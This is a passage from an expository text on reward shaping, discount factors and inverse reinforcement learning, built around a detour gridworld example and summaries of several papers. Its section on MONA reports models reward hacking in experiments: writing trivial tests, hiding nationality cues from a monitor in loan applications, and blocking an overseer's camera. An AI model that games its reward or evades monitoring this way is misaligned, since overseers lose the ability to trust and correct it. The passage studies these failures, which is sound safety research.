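This learner takes the route through X, which every learner with a matching reward missed. Each sum is exactly 6.2 below the true return. The score is still the true reward plus a potential difference, and the theorem holds for any potential, even one that has become wrong. But the learner needs the true rewards at X and G, which demonstrations alone may not supply.

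The score also has to depend on where the learner actually ends up. If the command to enter D2 now leaves the learner at D1, a score computed from the actual transition is −0.8, the same as for any other wait. But if the program has stored one advantage for each command, the attempt still scores 0. The farsighted learner then pushes against the obstacle forever, because a total of 0 is higher than −0.9. Fu and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that a potential difference attached to an action stops being one when the action leads to a different state.

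### How much lookahead an imperfect value needs

Some learners look a few moves ahead, which puts them between the greedy learner and the fully farsighted one. For each possible plan of k moves, such a learner adds up the true rewards, then adds the discounted value of the state it would reach. It takes the first move of the best plan and plans again.

When D2 is blocked and the learner still uses the old values, one step of lookahead leaves it waiting at D1. With two steps, it doesn't leave S. The plan "wait, then go to D1" seems to be worth −0.9 + 0.81 × 8 = 5.58, while "go to D1, then X" is worth 5.3. After waiting once, the learner faces the same comparison and waits again. With three steps, the plan through X reaches G and no longer depends on the outdated value of D1. That plan is still worth 5.3, and every plan that delays the detour is now worth less, so the learner leaves S.

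The old values are too high by 0.9 at S and 1 at D1, but the greedy learner ends with −1 when it could have had 5.3. It loses 6.3 because it acts on the same error at every step.

*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) shows how such errors add up, using a problem in which every value is off by ε and acting greedily loses on the order of εγ/(1 − γ). The problem has one row of states with no cost and another with a cost of 1 per step, and the learner can enter either row at each step. The true costs to come differ by 1, but the estimates are all close to 0.5 and slightly lower for the costly row, so the learner chooses that row every time.

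Looking k steps ahead reduces the bound on the loss to the order of εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ), if one policy achieves the best k-step total from every state. At γ = 0.9, the multiplier on ε is 9 for one step, 2.7 for three and 0.5 for ten. One step is enough when the learned values are exact, because ε is then 0, but the learner has to plan over the whole task if the values are useless.

THOR adds the learned value to the reward as a potential difference and trains the learner to maximise the total over k steps. In the experiments, the value function was fitted to recorded trajectories from a trained expert agent. On simulated robots such as Hopper and Swimmer, the greedy version, with k = 1, learned very little, and the learner needed a k of about 20 to 30 per cent of the full episode to do well. The recordings for these tasks covered only a small part of the possible states, so the values were probably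 poor elsewhere. In Mountain Car, a much simpler task, the greedy version did well on average.

More lookahead generally helped, but a full horizon wasn't always necessary. In a difficult version of Acrobot, with 200-step episodes and a reward only for success, learners that looked 50 or 100 steps ahead clearly did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Shorter horizons also made results vary less between runs. These learners received the task's own reward, so the results don't show how well the method works with a reward inferred from the recordings.

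Even one step of lookahead can improve on the demonstrator. A standard result, which Sun and colleagues use, says that acting greedily on the exact value of someone's policy earns at least as much as that policy. A person with γ = 0.3 would go from S to B but, if placed at D1, would continue to G. With γ = 0.9, their behaviour from D1 is worth 8. A learner that acts greedily on this value takes the detour and earns 6.2, while the person earns only 1. However, the person never visits D1 when starting from S, so the learner couldn't get the 8 from recordings that all start at S.

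A demonstrator with γ below 0.1 would stay at D1 even if placed there, so D1 is worth 0. The greedy learner would then take B and need two steps of lookahead to find the detour.

### Progress as a reward

A learner that has only successful recordings can use progress as a value, for example by training a network to predict the number of steps left. Suppose Φ = 0.9^(steps left), which gives 0.729 for S, 0.81 for D1, 0.9 for D2 and 1 for G. The first three are the values those states would have if the only reward were 0.9 for reaching G.

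If the learner receives Φ as its reward for each state it enters, it earns 1 by finishing from D2 and 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 by waiting there forever. It therefore stops one move short of the goal, even though Φ measures progress with perfect accuracy.

Using the difference γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) as the reward removes this incentive. Each of the expert's moves gets a reward of 0, so the route from S to G totals 0. Waiting forever totals −0.729, whether the learner waits at S, D1 or D2, because the sum telescopes to −Φ(S).

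Here Φ isn't 0 at the final state G, which breaks the condition in Ng and colleagues' theorem. This is deliberate. There is no separate reward for reaching the goal, so the non-zero potential at G serves as one. If Φ(G) were 0, every route that ended at G and every way of waiting would total −0.729, so the learner would gain nothing by reaching G.

The potential at B matters for the same reason. Going to B gives a total of 0.9Φ(B) − 0.729, which is above 0 if Φ(B) is above 0.81. A network trained only on successful routes might mistakenly give B a value that high, and the learner would then end the episode there.

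*Case-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Temporal Coherence* (Nüßlein, Illium and colleagues, 2022) tested an early progress reward of this kind. A network learns whether one state can be reached from another within a few steps. The program uses this network to find the expert state most similar to the learner's current state. The reward is that expert state's position in the recording. If no expert state is similar enough, the learner receives a penalty.

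A parameter α sets whether the learner's reward is the position itself (α = 0) or the change in position (α = 1). Nüßlein and colleagues expect α = 0 to favour reaching late positions quickly, perhaps unreliably, and α = 1 to favour being far along by the end of the episode. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* similarly distinguishes between rewarding walking robots for the current level of Φ and for its improvement.

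The expert's states in the detour example are numbered from 0 at S to 3 at G. With α = 0, waiting at D2 earns 2 per step, or 20 in total, while finishing earns 3. But Nüßlein and colleagues gave every episode the same length by repeating the last observation after an early finish. If G kept giving a reward of 3 per step forever, finishing would earn 30, so this padding removes the reason to wait at D2.

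With α = 1, waiting earns nothing and finishing earns 1. But the change in position isn't exactly a potential difference, because the new position isn't multiplied by γ. If the learner could step back from D2 to D1, going forward and back would earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Finishing would still earn more here, but the rewards around a loop wouldn't cancel completely.

The experiments used one recording for each of four simulated tasks, with only every tenth state and no actions. Nüßlein and colleagues report that their method could still learn near-optimal policies from this data, while methods that imitate the expert more closely no longer could. However, they ran each method only three times per task, and the tasks fit the method's assumption that the expert was trying to reach a particular group of states.

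### An advantage mistaken for a reward

People may also use an advantage as a reward without realising it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that this happens when a program learns from people's preferences. People compare two short stretches of behaviour, and the program looks for a function whose sum over each stretch explains their choices. Most methods assume people prefer the stretch with more reward, so they treat the learned function as a reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people tend to prefer the stretch with better decisions, which would make the learned function an advantage.

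In the detour example, the step from S to D1 has a reward of −1 and an advantage of 0, while the step to B has a reward of +1 and an advantage of −5.2. A person who counts only the reward within the step would probably prefer B, but a person who judges the decision would almost always prefer D1. If the program treated the second person's preferences as evidence about reward, it would conclude that B is unpleasant and that the tolls carry no penalty.

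With an exact advantage, the mistake doesn't change what the learner does. The best score in every state is 0, so greedy and farsighted learners choose the same moves, and γ makes no difference. But adding the same constant to every score doesn't change comparisons between stretches of equal length, so preferences can't determine the constant. Suppose every learned score is the exact advantage plus k. At γ = 0.9, the expert's route returns 2.71k and waiting at S forever returns 10k − 6.2, so a farsighted learner never leaves S if k is above 0.85. If k is below −3.04, it goes to B to end the episode sooner. A greedy learner chooses the same moves whatever k is.

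Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using simulated preferences based on advantages. When they shifted the learned scores so that the best one in each state was 0, acting greedily and maximising the return gave the same results. Without the shift, the results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the total score around the best loop correctly predicted which approach would do better. As with matching rewards, a positive total encourages a farsighted learner to keep going forever, and a negative total encourages it to end the episode.

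They recommend that the comparisons include steps after an episode ends, with a reward of 0. This brought the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way. Learners improved faster with the mistaken reward than with the true one. The simulated preferences followed the theory by design, so these experiments show what happens if the theory is right, not whether people judge this way.

Chatbot developers often train a language model on preferences between replies and then have it maximise the score of each reply separately, which amounts to setting γ = 0. If the score is a reward, this ignores the rest of the conversation without justification. The theory also offers an explanation for this practice, because if the score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's effect on later turns and greedy choice is correct.

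### Leaving foresight to an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train greedily on purpose. They worry about rewards that are wrong in ways nobody notices. A farsighted learner may then find a plan, spread over several steps, that earns a high return but that the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", removes the incentive for it by training each action to maximise only

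immediate reward + approval

The approval is a prediction, made by an overseer, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another program. The learner receives no reward for an action's later results, so it gains nothing by preparing a trick for a later step. It still favors actions that are useful later if the overseer takes later effects into account.

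If the approval equals the discounted value of the next state, MONA follows the greedy rule from the start of the section. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA is then optimal if the values are V*, and at least as good as the expert if they are the values of the expert's policy. In the detour example, the learner takes the first toll only if the overseer's approval for going to D1 is more than 2 higher than for going to B. If D2 is blocked, an overseer who knows this can approve of X instead, so the learner doesn't stall.

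The method had three tests. In each of them, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received exactly the same rewards, and only the horizon differed.

| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning learned | What MONA learned |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass | more useful tests and better code |
| Remove nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | to hide clues to nationality in the wording | to decide without using nationality |
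| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | to block the camera and push in two boxes | to push in one box |

The first two tasks each had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the programming task, another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on its own tests, but MONA's code did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary learner described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then based its decision on the tone. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't detect this.

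This is good evidence that the horizon alone can determine whether a learner exploits a faulty reward. But Farquhar and colleagues designed the tasks so that exploitation would take more than one step, and they had to instruct the programming model to write bad code at first so that training could improve it. In another experiment, agents bidding in auctions didn't settle on the expected collusion under ordinary reinforcement learning, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

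Farquhar and colleagues also used the camera task to test imperfect approval, which they simulated by adding noise to the value function of a policy that behaved as intended. With more noise, the learner needed a longer horizon to complete the task, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' analysis. A longer horizon also made the learner more likely to block the camera. But even with considerable noise, the learner got good results without cheating at some intermediate horizons.

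The approval has to be a prediction, because approval based on measured results brings back the incentive that the short horizon removes. In a variant of the loan task, the approval for a rewritten application depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The learner was still greedy, but it again learned to encode nationality because doing so improved the copy's decisions.

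MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could hard-code the expected answer for each test. The learner still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. Making each step small enough to check helps with both problems, but it is hard to know how small a step has to be.

MONA's main drawback is that the learner can't discover a good plan whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and would not have approved it in advance. Because of this drawback, and because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They proposed it for future systems whose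 plans people may not be able to judge.

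## Inferring a goal when the expert's planning horizon is unknown

In MONA, the overseer can approve of the step to D1 only by knowing what lies beyond it. An observer who has only demonstrations must infer what lies beyond it from the expert's moves. That inference depends on how far ahead the observer assumes the expert was looking, and the demonstrations are rarely enough to determine how far the expert actually looked.

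### Assuming no foresight at all

Suppose an observer using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. For any deterministic policy π, the reward

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

makes π the only optimal policy. This works equally well for a chess champion and for a program that always moves the leftmost piece it can. An explanation that fits every possible policy says nothing about what the expert wanted. The reward is just a list of the expert's actions with a 1 beside each, so a learner that maximises it is copying, as in behavioural cloning. (It is also the fixed reward that Ciosek used for imitation.) For states the expert never visited, the list is blank.

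In the detour example, the observer assigns a reward to entering each state and 0 to waiting. If γ = 0 and each of the expert's moves is strictly the best one available, then D1, D2 and G must all have rewards above 0, D1 must have a higher reward than B, and D2 must have a higher reward than X. The short-sighted observer therefore has to conclude that the expert likes D1 for its own sake, although the true reward at D1 is −1.

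Now suppose a bridge opens from S straight to G. The expert would cross it, because 10 is more than the 6.2 from the detour. But the short-sighted reading doesn't rank D1 against G, because the expert never had to choose between them. Rewards of 1 for D1, D2 and G fit the recordings, and so do rewards of 5, 1 and 1. With the first set, a greedy learner at S has no preference between D1 and G. With the second, it goes to D1 instead of crossing the bridge and loses 3.8 of the true return.

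Assuming γ = 0.9 makes the right explanation possible, because the true rewards now fit. It doesn't rule out the others. Three rewards of 1 still fit, and so does a reward of 0 everywhere. If d₁, d₂ and g are the inferred rewards at D1, D2 and G, a learner with γ = 0.9 prefers the bridge to the detour only if

g > d₁ + 0.9d₂ + 0.81g, that is, if 0.19g > d₁ + 0.9d₂

With the true rewards, the condition is 1.9 > −1.9, which is true, so the learner crosses. With three rewards of 1, it becomes 0.19 > 1.9, which is false, so the learner takes the long way round to collect more of them.

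An observer can break the tie by preferring simple explanations. At γ = 0.9, a single prize at G and 0 everywhere else explains the whole route, and a learner with that reward crosses the bridge. The learned reward leaves out the tolls but has the right destination. At γ = 0, a single prize isn't enough, because each of the three moves needs its own reward.

### Ninety-nine boring days

A model that gets a person's goal wrong can predict their behaviour better than one that gets it right. Steinhardt and Evans, two researchers writing on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the correct goal could predict all 100, but only if everything else in it is also right. If it wrongly predicts that the person will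 take two days off, it gets 98 days right, one fewer than the model with the wrong goal.

The problem gets worse as the goal moves further away. With 999 boring days, the mistaken model is right 99.9 per cent of the time, so the correct one must make almost no errors to do better.

The available data make this harder. Observers usually have short records of many different people, rather than the years of data on one person that would show a plan unfolding. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with opinion polls that question a new sample each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her and 4 per cent away. Similarly, two people who act differently today may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan. Even companies that track individuals for years see only part of their lives. A website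 may record a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or the internship it led to.

Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own argument. Someone who studies for an exam studies differently from someone who loves studying. The exam-taker chooses certain topics and skips others, and a model that includes the exam could predict these details. If models are scored on how accurate their probabilities are for fine-grained behaviour, the correct model might still score higher.

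They call this reasonable but point to a case in which similar reasoning failed. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, so one would expect tree-based language models to predict the next word best. For years, models that used only the last few words did better. The tree structure mattered mainly in sentences with long or nested dependencies, which were too rare to have much effect on the average score. The example is dated, since today's large language models use long stretches of context and predict text far better than those simple models did. Distant structure can evidently improve prediction given enough data and a flexible enough model, but an observer with a few recordings of one expert has neither.

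One possible remedy is to give more weight to the predictions that depend most on the person's goal. In the example, day 100 provides more evidence about the goal than the other 99 days together. The person's response to a shortcut would be just as informative. The model in which the person enjoys boredom predicts that they will continue the boring task even when a quicker way to the goal becomes available, which is the same mistake as ignoring the bridge from S to G.

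### Procrastination

So far a single number, γ, has described the expert's patience, but people's patience is often less consistent. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, and finishing gives her a reward of R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. She puts the task off until the last possible day and then does it.

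No value of γ explains this pattern by itself. With ordinary discounting, waiting a day multiplies the value of doing the task by γ. If that value is positive, waiting makes it smaller, so she should start at once, and if it is negative, she should never do the task.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain it. Under this rule, the weight of a reward falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly later. Suppose Alice divides anything t days away by 1 + t, the reward arrives the day after she works, and R is 2.5. She then compares

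work today: −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25

work tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33

Doing the task tomorrow looks better to her than doing it today, so she waits. The next day she makes the same comparison and waits again. On the last day the only alternative is never doing the task, which is worth 0, so she works. Throughout, she values the result at two and a half times the effort it takes.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference programs on Alice's choices. The first assumed that she was optimal apart from random mistakes, and estimated how often she made them. The second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After Alice had waited six days, the first program assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, meaning that R was less than the cost of working. When she finished on the last day, it inferred that she made a lot of random mistakes, and its estimate of R returned to roughly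 what it had been before the nine days of observation. The second program never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

This example has only one simulated person, whose pattern suits the second program. But it shows that an observer who treats γ as unknown can still reach a wrong conclusion if they don't consider the person's real pattern of patience.

### The man who replaced bus engines

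Economists have inferred motives from real long-term decisions for decades. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace worn engines. For the newer buses, a replacement cost $9,499 on average, and the benefits came later, as lower running costs and fewer breakdowns. On buses that had at least one replacement, he replaced the engine after about five years and a little over 200,000 miles on average.

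Researchers before Rust usually started from known costs and worked out the best time to replace a machine. Rust called his task the "inverse" problem, because he started from Zurcher's decisions and worked back to the costs. He had ten years of monthly records and based his estimates on 104 buses.

In the model, Zurcher chooses each month between keeping an engine and replacing it. Keeping it has a running cost that rises in proportion to its mileage. Replacing it has a larger, fixed cost and sets the mileage back to 0. A random term stands for whatever Zurcher knew and Rust didn't, such as an odd noise from the engine. Shum points out in *Lecture notes* that without this term the model couldn't explain why Zurcher replaced one engine and kept another with the same mileage. Rust's program tried different costs, solved the whole planning problem for each, and kept the costs that made the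 recorded decisions most probable.

Rust did this for a short-sighted Zurcher, with a discount factor of 0, and for a forward-looking one, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the analysis after correcting a small error in how earlier programs grouped the mileage readings. The table gives his results for the newer buses, in the model's cost units.

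| | Short-sighted (γ = 0) | Forward-looking (γ = 0.9999) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing an engine | 8.30 | 11.73 |
| Monthly running cost for each 5,000 miles on the engine | 0.110 | 0.0048 |
| Log-likelihood of the data | −2,727.66 | −2,725.28 |

The short-sighted model leaves out later savings, but it fits almost as well if running costs rise with mileage about 23 times as fast. The log-likelihoods differ by only 2.4, so the data are about 11 times as probable under the forward-looking model. This is a small difference for 3,864 monthly observations, but Rust's summary of the records lists only 27 replacements on these buses, and in the other months Zurcher mostly left the engine alone.

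A statistical test rejects the short-sighted model for the newer buses with a p-value of 0.029. The p-value is 0.052 for an older group and 0.0003 for all the buses together. Ferrall concludes that Rust's rejection of short-sightedness holds up. But the test compares only two discount factors, so it doesn't show how patient Zurcher was.

Converting the estimates into money separates the two models much more clearly. If we scale each model's replacement cost to Rust's figure of $9,499, an engine with 200,000 miles costs about $156 a month more to run than a new one under the forward-looking model, compared with about $5,000 a month more under the short-sighted model. Over five years, saving $156 a month adds up to about $9,400, roughly the price of the replacement.

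Another problem with the short-sighted model is that its estimates imply that keeping an engine is cheaper than replacing it, in any given month, until the engine has done about 378,000 miles. But Zurcher made every replacement on these buses at 273,400 miles or earlier, so under the model all of them must be due to the random term. Rust had no direct figures for running costs or breakdowns. A few garage bills might have been better evidence of Zurcher's foresight than thousands more monthly observations.

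### Why choices reveal so little about patience

The near tie between the two models has a mathematical explanation. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend an earlier result to describe every reward function that makes an expert's policy optimal. For a discount factor γ, these are the functions of the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) − penalty(s, a)

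The penalty is 0 for the expert's own actions and can be any non-negative number for the others. As in the theorem that Rolland and colleagues restate, V can be any function of states and γ any discount factor, so the expert's choices alone can't rule out any level of patience.

Rust could compare two discount factors only because he had restricted running costs to rise linearly with mileage. If his model had allowed a separate running cost at each mileage, it could have matched the observed replacement rates exactly even with a short-sighted Zurcher.

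In the detour example, patience and the size of the prize can stand in for each other. Suppose the observer knows every reward except the prize g at G. The expert's first move shows that the detour beats B, so

−1 − γ + γ²g > 1, that is, g > (2 + γ)/γ²

| Assumed γ | Smallest prize that explains the detour |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.05 |
| 0.9 | 3.58 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 210 |

A patient expert with a modest goal makes the same moves as an impatient expert with an enormous one.

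The observer could separate the two explanations by changing what happens later without changing the immediate rewards. If the prize at G disappeared, an expert who wanted the prize would take B, while one who simply liked D1 would still go there. Told that the company would scrap a bus next month, a forward-looking Zurcher would have stopped replacing its engine, while a short-sighted one would have carried on as before. Ordinary recordings contain few such changes.

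### Assuming a shorter horizon on purpose

The expert's discount factor is hard to find, but Xu and colleagues argue that using the true one can be a mistake even when it is known. With few demonstrations, an observer may get a better policy by assuming that the expert is less patient than they are. Their method uses one discount factor throughout, both to infer the reward and to plan with it, unlike a schedule that raises γ during training.

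They call this the effective discount factor, γ̂, and the expert's true one γ₀. The loss is the largest gap, over all starting states, between the expert's return and the learned policy's return, measured with the true reward and γ₀. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 2Rε/(1 − γ̂)² + R(γ₀ − γ̂)/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)]

where ε = √[ln(|S|K/2δ)/2N]

R is the largest possible reward per step, |S| the number of states, and N the number of recorded state-action pairs. K is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ̂.

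The part containing ε is the inference error, which comes from having too little data to find the right reward. It shrinks as N grows. It rises steeply with γ̂, because an error in the reward of one state affects the values of all the states that lead to it, and with a longer horizon the error affects more distant states.

The other part is the horizon error, the price of planning with the wrong discount factor. It is 0 when γ̂ equals γ₀. The formula becomes simpler if each discount factor is turned into an approximate number of steps, h = 1/(1 − γ̂) for the learner and h₀ = 1/(1 − γ₀) for the expert. The bound is then

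R × (2εh² + h₀ − h)

Each extra step of horizon removes one unit of horizon error but adds more inference error than the step before. The figures below use R = 1, γ₀ = 0.99 and ε held at 0.01.

| γ̂ | Horizon h | Inference error | Horizon error | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 99 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 90 | 92.0 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 12.5 | 75 | 87.5 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100.0 |
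| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 200.0 |

The bound is lowest at a horizon of 25 steps, a quarter of the expert's 100. With 16 times as much data, ε would fall to 0.0025 and the best horizon would be the expert's own.

These figures illustrate the trade-off but don't predict how well a learner will do. No policy can lose more than 100 here, so even the best bound in the table guarantees little. If nearly every policy can be optimal, reaching ε = 0.01 in a task with 100 states and nine actions would take about 1.1 million recorded pairs. The proof also has a gap. In the theorem, the inference error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but in the detailed derivation in the appendix, it grows with √N.

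Xu and colleagues prove that K never falls as γ̂ rises. In a task of the size just mentioned, K is 1 at γ̂ = 0 and can be a 92-digit number near γ̂ = 1. They conclude that a short horizon prevents overfitting, or fitting the chance features of a small sample, because it leaves fewer policies to choose from.

At γ = 0, K is 1 only if one fixes in advance which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. IRL chooses the reward, so it can still explain any policy at γ = 0, consistent with the earlier result. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that any policy could be optimal if rewards were arbitrary. A short horizon may help simply because it keeps a mistake about one state from spreading to the rest.

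### Four experiments with short horizons

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid, with ten random versions of each.

| Task | Grid | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | +1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | +1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | +3 or +1 at 10 objects, depending on their colour |
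| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | +1 near objects of both colours, −1 near objects of one colour only, 0 elsewhere |

Every state had nine actions, and one move in ten was random. The experiments used two inverse reinforcement learning methods, one based on linear programming and one on maximum entropy. The expert had a discount factor of 0.99 in the linear-programming tests and a horizon of 20 steps in the maximum-entropy tests. Each learned policy's score was the number of states in which it chose a different action from the expert.

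The best horizon was shorter than the expert's in all four tasks, with both methods and every amount of data. With limited data, the number of errors first fell as the horizon grew, then rose sharply.

However, the best horizon was long when data were scarcest, fell sharply with a moderate amount, and then rose again as data increased. Xu and colleagues explain that when most states are missing from the recordings, a long horizon helps the learner use the few states it has seen to work out what to do in the rest. The advice to shorten the horizon therefore applies best to moderate amounts of data, not the smallest.

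When the recordings covered almost every state, linear programming made few errors even with γ̂ close to 0, because it was copying the expert state by state. The maximum-entropy method couldn't copy this way because its reward had to be a weighted sum of a few features and couldn't single out individual actions.

Nobody knows the best horizon in advance, so Xu and colleagues chose it by cross-validation. They inferred a reward from 80 per cent of the recorded pairs at each of 20 discount factors, then kept the discount factor whose policy made the fewest errors on the remaining 20 per cent. The resulting policies were almost as good as those from a method that used comparisons with the expert in every state, and clearly better than policies based on the true discount factor.

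Some details of the tests may have favoured short horizons. The linear-programming method treated states without demonstrations as dead ends, which distorts long-run values more than short-run ones. In the maximum-entropy tests, the total number of demonstrated states stayed the same at every horizon, so a shorter horizon meant more separate recordings, each from a random starting point. The result is more believable because the two methods agree even though their possible biases differ. But the error count ignores how much each mistake loses. In the detour example, going to B and going through X would each count as one error, though one loses 5.2 and the other 1.

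### When the discount factor is slightly wrong

Policies that agree with the expert can come from a reward that is far from the expert's own. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how far apart the two rewards can be. They measured the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

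They prove that if an observer assumes any discount factor other than the expert's true one, however close, nothing can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The result holds under the usual assumptions about experts, including that they are perfectly optimal or that they make mistakes less often when more is at stake. The only requirement on the environment is that actions affect what happens next.

The reason is that potential differences cancel only at the discount factor used to compute them. Suppose the expert's discount factor γ is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. The expert's route is still optimal at 0.9. The observer can add 0.9Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the true rewards without changing which policies are optimal at 0.9. Let Φ be 100 at D1 and 0 everywhere else.

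| Move | True reward | Reward with the potential difference |
|---|---|---|
| S to D1 | −1 | 89 |
| D1, wait | 0 | −10 |
| D1 to D2 | −1 | −101 |
| D1 to X | −2 | −102 |
| D2 to G | +10 | +10 |

At γ = 0.9, this reward favours the expert's route over waiting at D1. The expert's route returns 89 − 90.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, as before, while going to D1 and waiting there forever returns −1. At γ = 0.89, the expert's route returns 7.0 and waiting at D1 returns 8.1. A learner that combines the inferred reward with the expert's real discount factor therefore stays at D1 and never reaches the goal.

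This is a worst case, and the example depends on a potential ten times as large as the biggest true reward. An observer who preferred small or simple rewards would never choose it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward, which the observer doesn't know. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

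They found the same sensitivity to errors about how actions change the state. But an observer who misjudges how often the expert makes random mistakes still ranks policies correctly, because this error changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Misjudging how the expert discounts the future is more harmful, and it is easy to do because estimates of how people discount vary widely.

### Good behaviour and correct goals

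Xu and colleagues recommend using a discount factor that differs from the expert's, while Skalse and Abate warn against it. Both can be right because IRL can be used either to imitate an expert or to find out what someone wants, a distinction Skalse and Abate make. For imitation, the inferred reward can be wrong as long as it leads to good behaviour. Xu and colleagues judge their method by the behaviour it produces in the environment where the expert acted. They also plan with the same discount factor they used to infer the reward, so errors in the discount factor and the reward can offset each other.

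In the detour example, an observer who assumes γ = 0.4 and knows the other rewards might infer a prize of 16 at G. A learner that plans with both the wrong γ and the wrong prize values the detour at −1 − 0.4 + 0.16 × 16 = 1.16, just above the 1 at B, so it follows the expert and earns the expert's true return. If the bridge from S to G then opens with a toll of 12, the learner values crossing at 16 − 12 = 4 and crosses. Its true return is −2, while the expert would have taken the detour for 6.2.

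A new situation can expose a wrong goal in this way, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that even predicting someone correctly in every new situation wouldn't be enough to show that the inferred goal is right. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the risks, or may believe that he would start again whatever he did. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of circumstances. Yet most people wouldn't want an assistant that knew Bob well to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

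People can tell an addiction from a preference because they know something about both, but Steinhardt and Evans think this knowledge is hard to turn into formal assumptions. One proposal is to learn mainly from decisions that people made carefully, after taking time, consulting experts or trying out the alternatives. Such decisions are probably better evidence of what people want than their habits are, but Steinhardt and Evans consider it an unsolved problem to turn this idea into a practical and safe algorithm.
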